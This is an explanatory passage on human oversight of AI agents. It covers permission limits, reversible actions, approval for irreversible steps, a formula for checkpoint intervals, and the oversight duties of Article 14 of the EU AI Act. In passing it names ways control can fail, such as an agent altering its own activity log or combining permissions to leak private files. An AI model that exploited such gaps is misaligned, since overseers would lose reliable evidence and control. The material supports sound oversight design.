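Restricted permissions work like an exclusion region. An agent that summarises sales figures needs to read one database, but it does not need to change it or send email. The drawback is that the agent stops whenever a task needs something outside its permissions, and a busy user will be tempted to grant broad access once and leave it in place. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read private files and send messages could leak the contents of those files. The operator therefore has to review the whole set of permissions each time it grows.

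The mechanism that enforces a permission is a standby protection, so it can have hidden failures. Staff should test it by attempting forbidden actions from the agent's account. They should also keep the activity log where the agent cannot write to it, because a log the agent can alter is not independent evidence.

When an agent's actions are reversible, the operator has time to correct a mistake after it happens and does not have to catch it beforehand. An agent can prepare a draft instead of sending it, move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, and work on a copy of a program that a person later merges into the original. This requires extra storage, delays the result and adds the work of merging. Some effects cannot be undone. A password cannot be made secret again once strangers have read it, and restoring a victim's files does not restore their confidentiality.

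Requiring approval only for irreversible actions can make the work more manageable. In Anthropic's data, about 0.8% of agent actions through its public interface appeared to be irreversible. At 30 seconds per approval, reviewing 1,000 actions would take more than eight hours, while reviewing only the eight irreversible ones would take four minutes. However, a model classified the actions in Anthropic's study, and an action that looks reversible may not be. Operators should therefore start with a fixed list of actions that always need approval, such as payments, publication and permanent deletion.

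Checkpoints are planned stops at which a person inspects the work before the agent continues. Suppose each inspection takes c minutes, the agent works for T minutes between inspections, and it makes a serious error once every M minutes on average. If everything after an error is wasted, the cost as a share of working time is approximately

c/T + T/(2M).

The first term is the time spent inspecting and the second is the work lost. The total is lowest when T = √(2cM). With five-minute inspections and an error every 250 minutes, T is 50 minutes.

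| Minutes between checkpoints | Inspection | Lost work | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 2% | 52% |
| 50 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 40% | 42.5% |

The formula assumes that the inspector catches every error and that undoing the work takes no time. If the inspector catches only half the errors at each checkpoint, the best interval falls to about 29 minutes and the total overhead rises to about 35%. Even this estimate is optimistic if inspecting more often makes people less careful. An irreversible action needs its own checkpoint immediately before it, whatever the interval.

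What the inspector checks matters as much as when they check it. An agent's summary comes from the same model that may have made the mistake, so it can repeat the mistake in confident prose. The inspector should look instead at the changed files, the results of tests the agent did not write, or the account balance at the bank.

An AI agent is easier to stop safely than a car. Most office software can wait an hour for a person, whereas a car that stops in a motorway lane in fog creates a new danger. But an agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies, so developers need to define safe stopping points in advance.

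### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require providers of some AI systems to make this kind of oversight possible. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in recruitment, law enforcement and the safety of electricity supply. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

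- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

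For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Whether Article 14 covers a general office or coding agent depends on how the agent is used.

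Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum lead time or detection rate. A provider could supply a stop button and a clear manual for a system whose failures nobody can anticipate. Whether that counts as effective oversight will depend on how regulators and courts interpret the duty to let people detect anomalies. An assessor can make the duty concrete by asking which failures an overseer could detect, from what evidence, and how long before it is too late to stop the system.
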